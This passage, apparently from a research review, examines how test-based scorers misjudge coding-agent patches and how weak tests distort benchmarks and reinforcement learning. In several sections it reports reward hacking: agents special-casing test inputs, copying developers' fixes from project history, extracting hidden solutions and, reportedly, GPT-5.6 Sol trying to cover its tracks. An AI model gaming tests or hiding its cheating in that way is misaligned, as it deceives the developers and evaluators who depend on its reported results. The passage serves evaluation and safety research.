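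METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as good if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. Disagreements over finishing touches are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

These figures don't show that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Each model submitted its patch without feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a pull request after review. Newer models may also do better, and the maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

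The 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 issues, provide a small check for false rejections. The maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one issue. This seems to conflict with the high rates of unfair tests in the audits, but METR didn't choose these patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 18%. Maintainers can also refuse a patch for poor quality even if it fixes the issue, so a functionally correct patch that failed both the tests and the review would not count as a false rejection here.

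Acceptance rates in live projects are also lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents. Maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the group, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. This comparison is looser than METR's because the tasks differ and maintainers can decline a pull request for reasons unrelated to its code.

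### More than one valid solution

Gorinova and colleagues also object to tests that come from a single reference solution, because these can depend on how the developers divided the code into functions and what inputs each function takes. They argue that this is fair only if the task leaves the agent no real choice in either. But developers also ask agents to design interfaces and reorganise code, where good solutions may have little in common.

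The paper overstates the problem when it describes SWE-bench as grading patches by how closely they match the reference patch. Hidden tests run the code, so a differently written fix such as `limit <= count` can pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most of its tests allow reasonable alternatives. The argument applies better to open-ended work, which SWE-bench largely leaves out because each task needs a clear issue and a merged fix.

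Gorinova and colleagues suggest *property tests* as one remedy, which check a rule that every correct solution should satisfy. For the rate limiter, the rule could be that if the service blocks a client at one count, it also blocks that client at every higher count. Candidate B (`count == limit`) breaks this rule, while the reference patch and candidate A satisfy it. The faulty code satisfies it too, so the suite would still need a test at exactly the limit. The instructions would also have to name any new function that the tests call.

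Rules about design are harder to write. A benchmark could require patches to reuse existing code, but a grader would have to decide when two pieces of code are similar enough to share an implementation. Gorinova and colleagues consider reliable grading of such rules an open problem. They all work at Tessl, whose blog published two of the evaluation methods they recommend, so they have a stake in this approach.

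## What happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect scorer?

A system that needs one acceptable patch can keep generating candidates until its scorer accepts one. If the scorer sometimes rejects correct patches, the system needs more attempts. If it sometimes accepts wrong ones, the search can end with a wrong patch. Three numbers determine how often that happens on a given issue:

- p, the share of the model's candidates that are correct
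- t, the share of correct candidates that the scorer accepts
- f, the share of wrong candidates that the scorer accepts

The chance that an accepted patch is correct is:

- pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For example, suppose the scorer accepts 95% of correct patches (t = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10). On an issue where 20% of candidates are correct (p = 0.20), 1,000 candidates include 200 correct patches, of which the scorer accepts 190, and 800 wrong ones, of which it accepts 80, so 190 of the 270 accepted patches (70%) are correct. On a harder issue where p is 0.02, the scorer accepts 19 correct patches and 98 wrong ones out of 1,000 candidates, so only 16% of accepted patches are correct, even though t and f are the same.

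### More attempts, same reliability

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. On the harder issue, a system that submits the first accepted patch would do as follows:

| Maximum attempts | Submits a patch | Submits a correct patch | Submits a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 71.2% | 11.6% | 59.6% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 16.2% | 83.6% |

More attempts make the system more likely to submit something, but five out of six submissions are wrong however long it searches. Reducing false acceptances would help far more than reducing false rejections. If f fell from 0.10 to 0.01, the share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 16% to 66%. Raising t to 1, so that the scorer never rejected a correct patch, would raise that share only to 17%.

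The calculation assumes that each candidate is an independent sample from the same model and that p, t and f stay constant. The scorer's mistakes don't have to be random. A weak test may pass the same wrong patch every time, in which case f is the share of wrong candidates that the test passes. But the rates must be specific to the issue in question, because averages over many issues can mislead.

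Suppose a system faces one issue of each kind above. With one attempt at each, 46% of its accepted patches would be wrong on average. With 50 attempts at each, 57% would be wrong, although the rate for each issue stays the same. The system usually finds an acceptable patch for the easier issue within a few attempts, so the extra acceptances come mostly from the harder one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on short programming exercises from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection of basic Python problems. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. They used the original tests as the scorer, then checked which of the accepted programs were correct with the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

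Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, which limits what those models can gain from repeated sampling. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time in a single attempt and 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. For this reason, several models that Stroebl and colleagues tested could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Exercises with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

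They also considered the penalty for submitting a wrong program. In the two-issue example, suppose a correct patch is worth 1, a wrong one is worth -1 and submitting nothing is worth 0. The best limit is two attempts per issue, and with six or more the system does more harm than good on average. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. At lower penalties, the best limit varied widely between models because the share of wrong programs rose steeply with more attempts for some and only slowly for others.

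These were short exercises with human-written tests. Tests that a model writes for a real issue may be less accurate. The test suites that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Lu and colleagues accepted, on average, 50.2% of correct patches and 11.4% of wrong ones. If those rates held on an issue where 2% of candidate patches were correct, only 8% of the accepted patches would be correct.

### Why the highest score can be the worst choice

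A scorer that gives each patch a number lets the system compare all the candidates instead of stopping at the first one accepted. This usually helps, but a larger pool of candidates is also more likely to contain a wrong patch with an unusually high score.

For example, suppose that 20% of candidates are correct and score 0.8. Wrong candidates normally score 0.4, but one in a hundred scores 0.95, perhaps because its work record ends with a persuasive summary. The results would be:

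| Candidates | Pool contains a correct patch | Highest-scoring patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 86% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 45% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 2% |

This scorer ranks a random correct patch above a random wrong one 99% of the time, so its AUC is 0.99. It selects very well from 16 candidates but very badly from 500, because a pool of 500 almost certainly contains one of the rare wrong patches that it ranks above the correct ones.

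Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues studied it in learned reward models in 2022 and, according to Stroebl and colleagues, found that optimising a proxy score can make true performance worse. This is a more serious problem than the limit on repeated sampling, where accuracy on each issue levels off but doesn't fall.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) mathematically analyses the conflict between the score and true quality. Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of n answers and compares it with one new answer from the same model. The pick scores at least as high with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the top score. With 16 answers, that is 94%. The result would be the same if the scores were random numbers, so a higher score after selection is no evidence that the answer is better. The loss in true quality can grow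 roughly in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of n. The paper's selection method doesn't always pick the top-scoring answer, which keeps the overestimate of quality within a fixed limit if the scorer's errors are normally distributed.

Whether selection gets worse with more candidates depends on how often wrong patches get the highest scores. Selection got worse with some of the verifiers that Shum and colleagues trained on little data, but not when Wei and colleagues used tests to choose among as many as 500 patches. A scorer that works well on eight candidates may therefore fail on a hundred.

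### Revising a patch until it passes

Many systems show the model why its patch failed and ask for a revision. Each new patch then depends on the scorer's feedback, so the attempts are no longer independent. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured the results on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*.

For each task, a model produced one patch with Agentless and one reproduction test with a separate tool. If the patch failed the test, the model used the logs to choose whether to change the code or the test. It could repeat this up to 15 times. Ahmed and colleagues then counted the patches that passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests.

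With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the original patches passed the generated test, but 50 of these failed the hidden tests. Revised patches passed the generated test on 22 of the other 220 tasks, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests. This raised the failure rate among all passing patches from 21.8% to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

The count of eight successful revisions also overstates the benefit. One of those eight patches had already passed the hidden tests before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five tasks out of 220. Some correct patches probably failed the generated test because the test was wrong, and changing a correct patch to satisfy a wrong test is likely to break it.

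One Django issue shows how a revision can fit the visible test too closely. The admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double ones. The generated test checked only the example from the issue, and the revised patch passed it by converting each value to JSON. The hidden test also included a value that JSON can't represent. The developers' fix displayed that value as ordinary text, but the revised patch displayed the placeholder for empty fields.

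Reading the test doesn't seem to be the main reason that revised patches pass it but fail the hidden tests. Hiding the test and reporting only whether the patch passed barely helped, as 13 of the 18 revised patches that passed still failed the hidden tests. Removing the other hints too still left 8 failures out of 14. These numbers are too small to rank the versions. The revised patches came from tasks where the original patch had failed its test, so many of these tasks were probably harder. By the acceptance formula, a larger share of passing patches should be wrong on harder tasks, even if the model isn't fitting its code to the test.

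Better tests reduced the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude the hidden tests that check the fix, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed them (5.8%) broke existing behaviour covered by the regression tests. With GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%). Those rates exclude errors that both sets of tests miss.

### Passing without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A model might write code that recognises the tested inputs, look up the answer or interfere with the grading. For example, Rajan found a passing patch in the SWE-smith training data that treated the exact path used in the test as a special case. However, a patch that fits one example too closely may still be an honest attempt at the task.

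A pass usually doesn't show which route the model took. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, removes this uncertainty with tests that contradict the specification. In the rate-limiter example, the instructions could say to block a client at the limit while the test requires the function to let the client through. No patch can satisfy both, so any pass shows that the model violated the instructions, and a model that always followed them would score zero. Rajan groups ImpossibleBench with other environments in which hacking is "known by construction".

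When a task's tests contradict its instructions, a pass doesn't show why the model violated the instructions. It might have been trying to get a high score, or it might have assumed the tests were more up to date. The model may also violate instructions at a different rate on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution can pass.

Cheating can substantially raise scores on ordinary tasks. *Arctic-SWE* reports 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by an agent running Qwen3.8-27B, with access to the internet and the project's full history. The agent passed 39 times (65%), and an audit found cheating in 19 attempts, most often using the developers' fix from the project's history. Without access to the internet or the full history, the agent passed 30 out of 60 times (50%), and the audit found no cheating. Passes fell by only nine, compared with 19 attempts that involved cheating, so the agent could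 probably have solved some of those tasks honestly. With so few attempts, chance could also explain part of the drop.

METR (2026) had a larger problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model cheated more often than any other publicly tested model. It exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to cover its tracks. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

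| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of the model's ability, because each way of treating the cheating attempts relies on a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts assumes that those tasks were as hard for the model as the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

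The choice also affects comparisons with other models. The lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

### How training spreads a scorer's mistakes

In all these cases, the model itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the scorer's mistakes can change the model too.

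Suppose again that the rate limiter's tests check only counts of 2 and 5 with a limit of 5. The model makes eight attempts, of which three behave like the correct candidate A, two behave like the wrong candidate B (`count == limit`) and three fail the tests. Passing attempts get a reward of 1 and failing attempts get 0, so the average is 0.625. Training subtracts this average, which leaves each passing attempt with 0.375, so attempts like A and attempts like B are reinforced equally. If instead two attempts behave like B and the other six fail, the average is 0.25 and each attempt like B gets 0.75. Training therefore reinforces each attempt like B more strongly when the model has found no correct solution.

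As with the labels used to train a verifier, consistent mistakes in the reward are more serious than random ones, which tend to average out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an experiment in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. A weak test's mistake is consistent, because it passes B every time. Zhang also cites work on arithmetic in which consistent false acceptances did much more damage than random ones and sometimes made training collapse.

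Zhang discusses a theory that predicts wrong answers will die out if the scorer accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (t > f). Most test suites meet this condition on average, but particular wrong patches, such as B, still pass every time.

The reward can also have faults unrelated to the tests. An agent runs commands by writing them in a set format, and the surrounding software often corrects small formatting mistakes or gives the agent a hint. If the patch then passes, the agent earns reward for the mistake as well as the patch. *Arctic-SWE* describes training a model with four billion parameters repeatedly on 160 tasks. With a standard setup that didn't penalise these mistakes, the success rate rose to about 70% and then collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. Giving no reward to attempts with invalid commands delayed the collapse until the 42nd pass, but some mistakes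 still earned reward because the software repaired them before the check. Checking the model's original text instead prevented the collapse. The first two setups still collapsed after the researchers fixed separate faults in the training system, which suggests that the reward was at least partly responsible.

### Why the MBPP experiment found little harm

Wrong fixes make up a few per cent of the passing patches in the open training sets that Rajan audited. To test whether such errors harm a model, Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP exercises. One received rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the standard for an answer before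 seeing the results.

The models then attempted 292 exercises that they hadn't trained on, and their answers were scored with the extra tests. The model trained on stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points in favour of the original tests to 0.74 points in favour of the stricter ones. The largest plausible loss was therefore well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

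The original tests overstated the model's progress. During training, the model passed them 8.37 percentage points more often than the other model passed the stricter tests. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed at about 15% throughout, so the model apparently wasn't learning to exploit the gaps. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them new ones. Results were similar for two other small models. The share still didn't grow when Zhang trained new copies of them for 800 steps, though a modest rise could have gone unnoticed for one of them.

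This is careful evidence about a narrow setting. Training improved both versions by only about two points overall on the new exercises, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points, near the upper end of the confidence interval, would be more than a third of that gain. The average could also hide harm to particular kinds of exercise. On new exercises whose original tests were weak, the model trained on stricter tests did 1.6 points better, but one of the other two models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

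The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was mistaken or used an invalid input. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect rewards, which would tend to produce a smaller difference than comparing an imperfect reward with a perfect one.

### When stricter tests helped

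The experiment in *Arctic-SWE* suggests the opposite. The researchers found training tasks where a plausible but wrong patch passed the tests. They made the tests stricter and checked that the reference patch still passed. This gave them 4,889 tasks, each with an original and a stricter version. They trained the same four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version.

After 200 steps, the model trained on stricter tests resolved 59.1% of a fixed set of 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other model never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 steps. The 3.6-point difference is about 17 tasks. The model trained on stricter tests was ahead at every step where the researchers compared the two, but most comparisons in the paper used one training run per version. Zhang's five runs better show how much results vary by chance.

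The stricter tests made progress during training look worse. The system retired a task once all eight attempts at it passed. By step 250, it had retired 29.0% of tasks under the stricter tests, compared with 40.9% under the original tests. The researchers treat the gap as an estimate of how many retirements were false successes. This is plausible, but some stricter tests may also have rejected correct patches, which would widen the gap.

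When weak tests pass eight wrong patches, the system retires the task and stops training on it, so the model loses the chance to learn the correct fix. The lower score on SWE-bench Verified might come from this lost practice as well as from the rewards for wrong patches. Running the experiment without retirements could separate the two effects.

The main differences from Zhang's experiment make a larger effect likely:

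- Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch. Zhang's check found such gaps in only 77 of the 250 training exercises.
- The *Arctic-SWE* model worked as an agent on whole repositories, with up to 100 turns per attempt. Zhang's models wrote a single short program.
- Training had more effect in *Arctic-SWE*. The starting model resolved 47.4% of the tasks, so the model trained on stricter tests had gained about 12 points by step 200.

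The two results are closer than they seem, because the 3.6 points gained from stricter tests are just under a third of the total improvement in *Arctic-SWE*, and Zhang's confidence interval doesn't rule out a loss of that relative size. Stricter tests probably help when many of the original tests are weak and the model is learning a lot from them, but neither experiment gives a reliable estimate for other models or tasks.

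A third experiment shows much greater damage. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that the verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five training runs showed the same pattern. More than half of the model's accepted answers were already hacks after its initial training on a set of examples, and nearly all were by the end of reinforcement learning.

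One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang's models made unrelated mistakes on different exercises, so rewarding one mistake taught them little about how to pass the next exercise. But a general method of fooling the scorer can earn reward on many tasks, and training will favour it if it succeeds more often than honest work. A low rate of hacking at the start of training is only limited reassurance, since a stronger model might find such a method later.

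Whether hacking takes over may be partly predictable. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes training runs on coding tasks in which a stronger verifier checked some of the answers. Before 16 of these runs, the researchers used measurements on a fixed set of answers to predict whether the checks would hold hacking below 2%, and 13 of the predictions were right. They also made a separate set of predictions for a trial in which the checks adapted during training, but those predictions failed.

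### Effects outside the coding tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to hack rewards in the kind of coding environments that AI companies use for training. Rajan and Zhang both cite the paper as evidence that learning to hack rewards can lead to *misalignment* (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) well beyond the original tasks.

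Zhang's small difference in coding ability doesn't contradict this, because the two experiments measured different outcomes and rewarded different behaviour. In Zhang's experiment, the rewarded programs looked like honest attempts with mistakes, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang suggests that the broader misbehaviour depends on the model learning to cheat, which ordinary mistakes may not teach it, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

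*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, a particular way to get a high score, from *reward-seeking*, a general tendency to adapt one's behaviour to whatever one believes will be rewarded. A model might learn to skip difficult tests without acquiring this wider tendency. To measure reward-seeking, the researchers gave versions of a model different beliefs about the grader and compared their behaviour. They examined two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. The training had made both models' behaviour more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader.

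These two models were deliberately made into reward hackers, so they don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Correcting the reward later may not fully reverse the effect. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a model trained with an accurate reward hacked only 3% of the time but kept the ability to hack.

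## How can a scorer be checked and made stricter?

If a test suite accepts a wrong patch, someone can add a test that rejects it. The new test may be faulty too, so it needs a check before anyone relies on it. Rajan runs each new test twice and counts it only if:

- the reference patch passes it
- the known wrong patch fails it

### What each half of the check catches

Suppose the rate limiter's tests accept candidate B (`count == limit`), which wrongly lets clients through above the limit. A model might write any of these tests to reject it:

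| New test | Reference patch | Candidate B | Candidate A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a count of 10 with a limit of 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| Allows a count of 11 with a limit of 10 | fails | passes | fails |
| Calls the function by a misspelt name | fails | fails | fails |
| Blocks a count of 11 with a limit of 10 | passes | fails | passes |
| Same, and allows a count of 4.5 with a limit of 5 | passes | fails | fails |

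The suite needs the fourth test. The first test doesn't reject B, and running it on the reference patch alone wouldn't reveal this. The test that allows a count of 11 repeats B's mistake, and the one with the misspelt name rejects B only because it crashes on every patch. Running these two tests on the reference patch exposes both faults.

The last test also passes the check, although it rejects candidate A (`count > limit - 1`), which is correct because request counts are whole numbers. The check uses only one correct patch, so it can't show whether a test accepts other valid solutions. Showing that requires more correct patches, written in different ways.

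### Using wrong patches to find missing tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified without waiting for a system to submit a wrong patch. Their method uses GPT-5 and works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the pull request's tests, and writes more tests, including corner cases.
2. It looks for tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them. The system keeps a rewritten test only if the reference patch passes it.
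3. A program finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs.
4. GPT-5 alters the reference patch to make *mutants*, plausible but faulty versions that still pass the original tests.
5. Three models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the reference patch after all. The system discards irrelevant mutants.
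6. The system runs the tests on the remaining mutants. If a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The mutants matter because a test can run a line without checking it properly. The rate limiter's function has only one line, so every test runs all of it, but a test at exactly the limit gives the same result for the reference patch and B. B would make a good mutant, while `limit <= count` would be an equivalent mutant, which should pass the tests.

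In one Django issue, the task was to pass database passwords through an environment variable, which must contain text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches that skip the conversion passed. Those patches fail a new test that uses a numeric password. The fault is real, but it would affect only users whose settings store the password as a number.

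Yu and colleagues ran the stricter tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, all from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average, and all 30 systems changed rank. The table gives the original top five systems' scores in per cent and their new ranks, along with results using tests from an earlier method, UTBoost.

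| System | Original tests | UTBoost | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 (1st) | 62.2 (5th) |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4 | 76.8 (2nd) | 65.4 (1st) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 (5th) | 61.2 (8th) |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 (3rd) | 63.8 (3rd) |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 (4th) | 61.8 (6th) |

Only 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, originally separated these five systems, so the changes in rank are less dramatic than they look. The general fall in scores matters more, if the rejected patches really are wrong.

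Some of the new tests rejected good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests by hand and found that, despite the safeguards in steps 2 and 6, 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches (15.2%) and lowered scores by 11.2 points. Almost a quarter of the reported rejections therefore come from tasks whose automatically generated tests the researchers had to correct.

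Yu and colleagues report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests reject. They also read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. Logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35) were the most common. The 19.8% is well above the estimate of about 11% from comparing older passing patches with the reference patches. The difference could come from better tests, different patches or remaining false rejections.

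Most of the effect came from the first and simplest step, in which GPT-5's initial tests caught a wrong patch on 190 tasks. Writing tests for lines that no test had run raised the total to 198, and using mutants raised it to 251.

### How UTBoost compares

Two of the same researchers had tried a simpler method a year earlier in *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o find where new tests belonged in a project and write the tests. They ran each test on the reference patch and on patches that had passed the benchmark. If the results differed, two team members decided by hand whether the original tests were at fault.

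For example, to resolve an issue in seaborn, a plotting library, a patch had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. In the original test, both coordinates of the same point are missing. One system's patch dropped missing values from each coordinate separately, so it passed this test but raised an error when only one coordinate was missing, a case that UTBoost's test covers.

Checking a scorer includes checking its tests and how it records their results. UTBoost found weak tests on 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks. It also found faults in the program that reads the benchmark's test logs. In one Django task, the program had recorded "Regression for #9362", a line of description, as the name of a test. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches.

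On the 11,041 newer patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 and caught a wrong patch on 10 tasks, while SWE-ABS's tests caught one on 251 tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of SWE-ABS's method, because UTBoost used an older model to write its tests and newer coding systems may no longer make some of the mistakes those tests catch. GPT-5's initial tests, written before SWE-ABS's coverage and mutant steps, already caught wrong patches on 19 times as many tasks as UTBoost's.

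### When a model says that a test works

Running every test on every patch takes time, so a developer might instead ask a model whether a new test rejects a wrong patch. Rajan measured how reliable such answers are, using wrong patches from the attacks on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to reject these patches, a model judge predicted whether each test would do so, and Rajan then ran the tests to check the predictions.

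In one version of the experiment, the system ran each new test on the reference patch before showing the test to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear pass or fail, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six such failures from another run and found a definite mistake in each. One Django test expected `escape()` to decode HTML, but the function is meant to encode it.

Over four runs, the judge claimed 92 times that a test would reject its target. Running the tests could settle 61 of these claims. For the rest, the test or the patch didn't work well enough to give a result. The judge was right 31 times out of 61:

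- 31 tests passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong one
- 14 failed on the reference patch
- 16 passed on both patches and so rejected nothing

The initial filter runs each test on the reference patch. All 14 tests that failed on that patch came from the run without the filter. With the filter, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases, and all 16 mistakes were tests that accepted the wrong patch. The filter removed tests that reject the reference patch, but not tests that accept a wrong one.

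The errors add up when a task needs several tests. Rajan counted a task as repaired only if the new tests rejected every known wrong patch for it. In the run without the filter, the judge marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The exact rate is uncertain with so few tasks, but a judge's approval is clearly a poor substitute for running the tests.

Rajan also found two faults in the checking software. A later run had overwritten a file of wrong patches, so the tests in the filtered runs targeted the wrong text in 19 cases out of 20. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted the code, ignored the rest and ran the tests. Neither fault produced an error message. In Rajan's corrected software, a patch that doesn't apply in full stops the check.

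The later version of the pipeline accepts a new test only after running it on both patches. It produced a working test for 290 (89.5%) of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one repaired task out of seven, because each of the 290 tests had to reject only one wrong patch.

The pipeline doesn't establish whether the new tests accept other correct solutions. On DeepSWE, Rajan wrote tests to reject 12 passing patches that models had judged wrong, then ran the tests on all 437 passing patches for the same tasks. The tests rejected those 12 and another 19 that no one had reviewed. Those 19 may contain the same errors, or the tests may be too strict.

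### Training models to write better tests

All these methods need a reference patch, which a selector working on a new issue doesn't have. One alternative is to train a model with reference patches so that it can later write better tests without them.

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two agents based on the same open model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The test agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any patch. The system accepts the test if it fails cleanly on the faulty code. The repair agent then uses the test's output to revise its patch up to five times. It can't change the test, so it can't weaken the test to suit its patch, but both agents could still misread the issue in the same way.

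In training, the system also runs each test on the reference patch and on up to eight other patches that the official tests have labelled correct or wrong. The reward depends on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct patches that the test accepts and the share of wrong patches that it rejects:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the faulty code or fails on the reference patch | 0 |
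| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Meets both conditions, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the rate limiter has four correct patches and four wrong ones, two of which behave like B. A test at exactly the limit accepts all the correct patches but rejects only the two wrong ones that don't behave like B. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the reward is 0.2. If a second check above the limit rejects the other two wrong patches, the reward rises to 1.0. Training a model only to separate the faulty code from the reference patch would not reward it for adding that check.

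Before training, the test agent wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without special training.

Tao and colleagues then measured how tests from different sources affected the repair agent. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, in per cent:

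| Tests used to revise the patch | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| From the original test agent | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| From the trained test agent | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| From GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| From the official tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The original repair agent resolved about 20 fewer tasks with tests from the untrained agent than with no tests, probably because it changed correct patches to satisfy wrong tests. With both agents trained, the system resolved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the starting model. Better first patches accounted for 7.1 points of this gain, and the tests added the other 4.3.

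The benefit may be smaller on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its score by 0.7 points, while the official tests raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each generated test targets a single behaviour, whereas a typical SWE-bench Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests. A typical SWE-bench Verified task has one.

### Paying a model for each wrong patch it catches

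Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained one 30-billion-parameter model to write both the patch and its test. During training, the system makes faulty variants of the model's patch, for instance by changing a comparison or a condition. It adds the model's other attempts at the same issue and keeps only the patches that fail the official tests. The reward for the test is:

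- the share of these wrong patches that the test detects
- plus 0.5 if it detects all of them
- minus 0.5 if it accepts the model's own patch and that patch is wrong
- minus 0.25 if it rejects the model's own patch and that patch is correct

A crash doesn't count as detecting a wrong patch. The model earns 3 points for a correct patch, more than all the other terms can offset, so it can't gain by writing bad patches with good tests.

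Suppose the model has fixed the rate limiter correctly and the wrong variants are `count == limit`, `count > limit`, `count < limit` and `True`. A test that checks only a count equal to the limit detects two of them and scores 0.5. A test that also checks counts one below and one above the limit detects all four and scores 1.5.

This formula rewards a test that rejects every patch. Such a test would detect all four variants and lose only 0.25 for rejecting the correct patch, so it would score 1.25, far more than the incomplete but valid test. The model doesn't seem to have learned to write such tests, since its tests also came to accept more correct patches. In a separate experiment, Mohsin and colleagues added a penalty for individual checks that reject correct patches, which raised the share of correct alternatives accepted from 78% to 84%.

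Before training, the typical test contained no assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected value, so it could fail only by crashing. Afterwards it contained 11. On a fixed set of labelled patches, the results were:

| Training | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches accepted |
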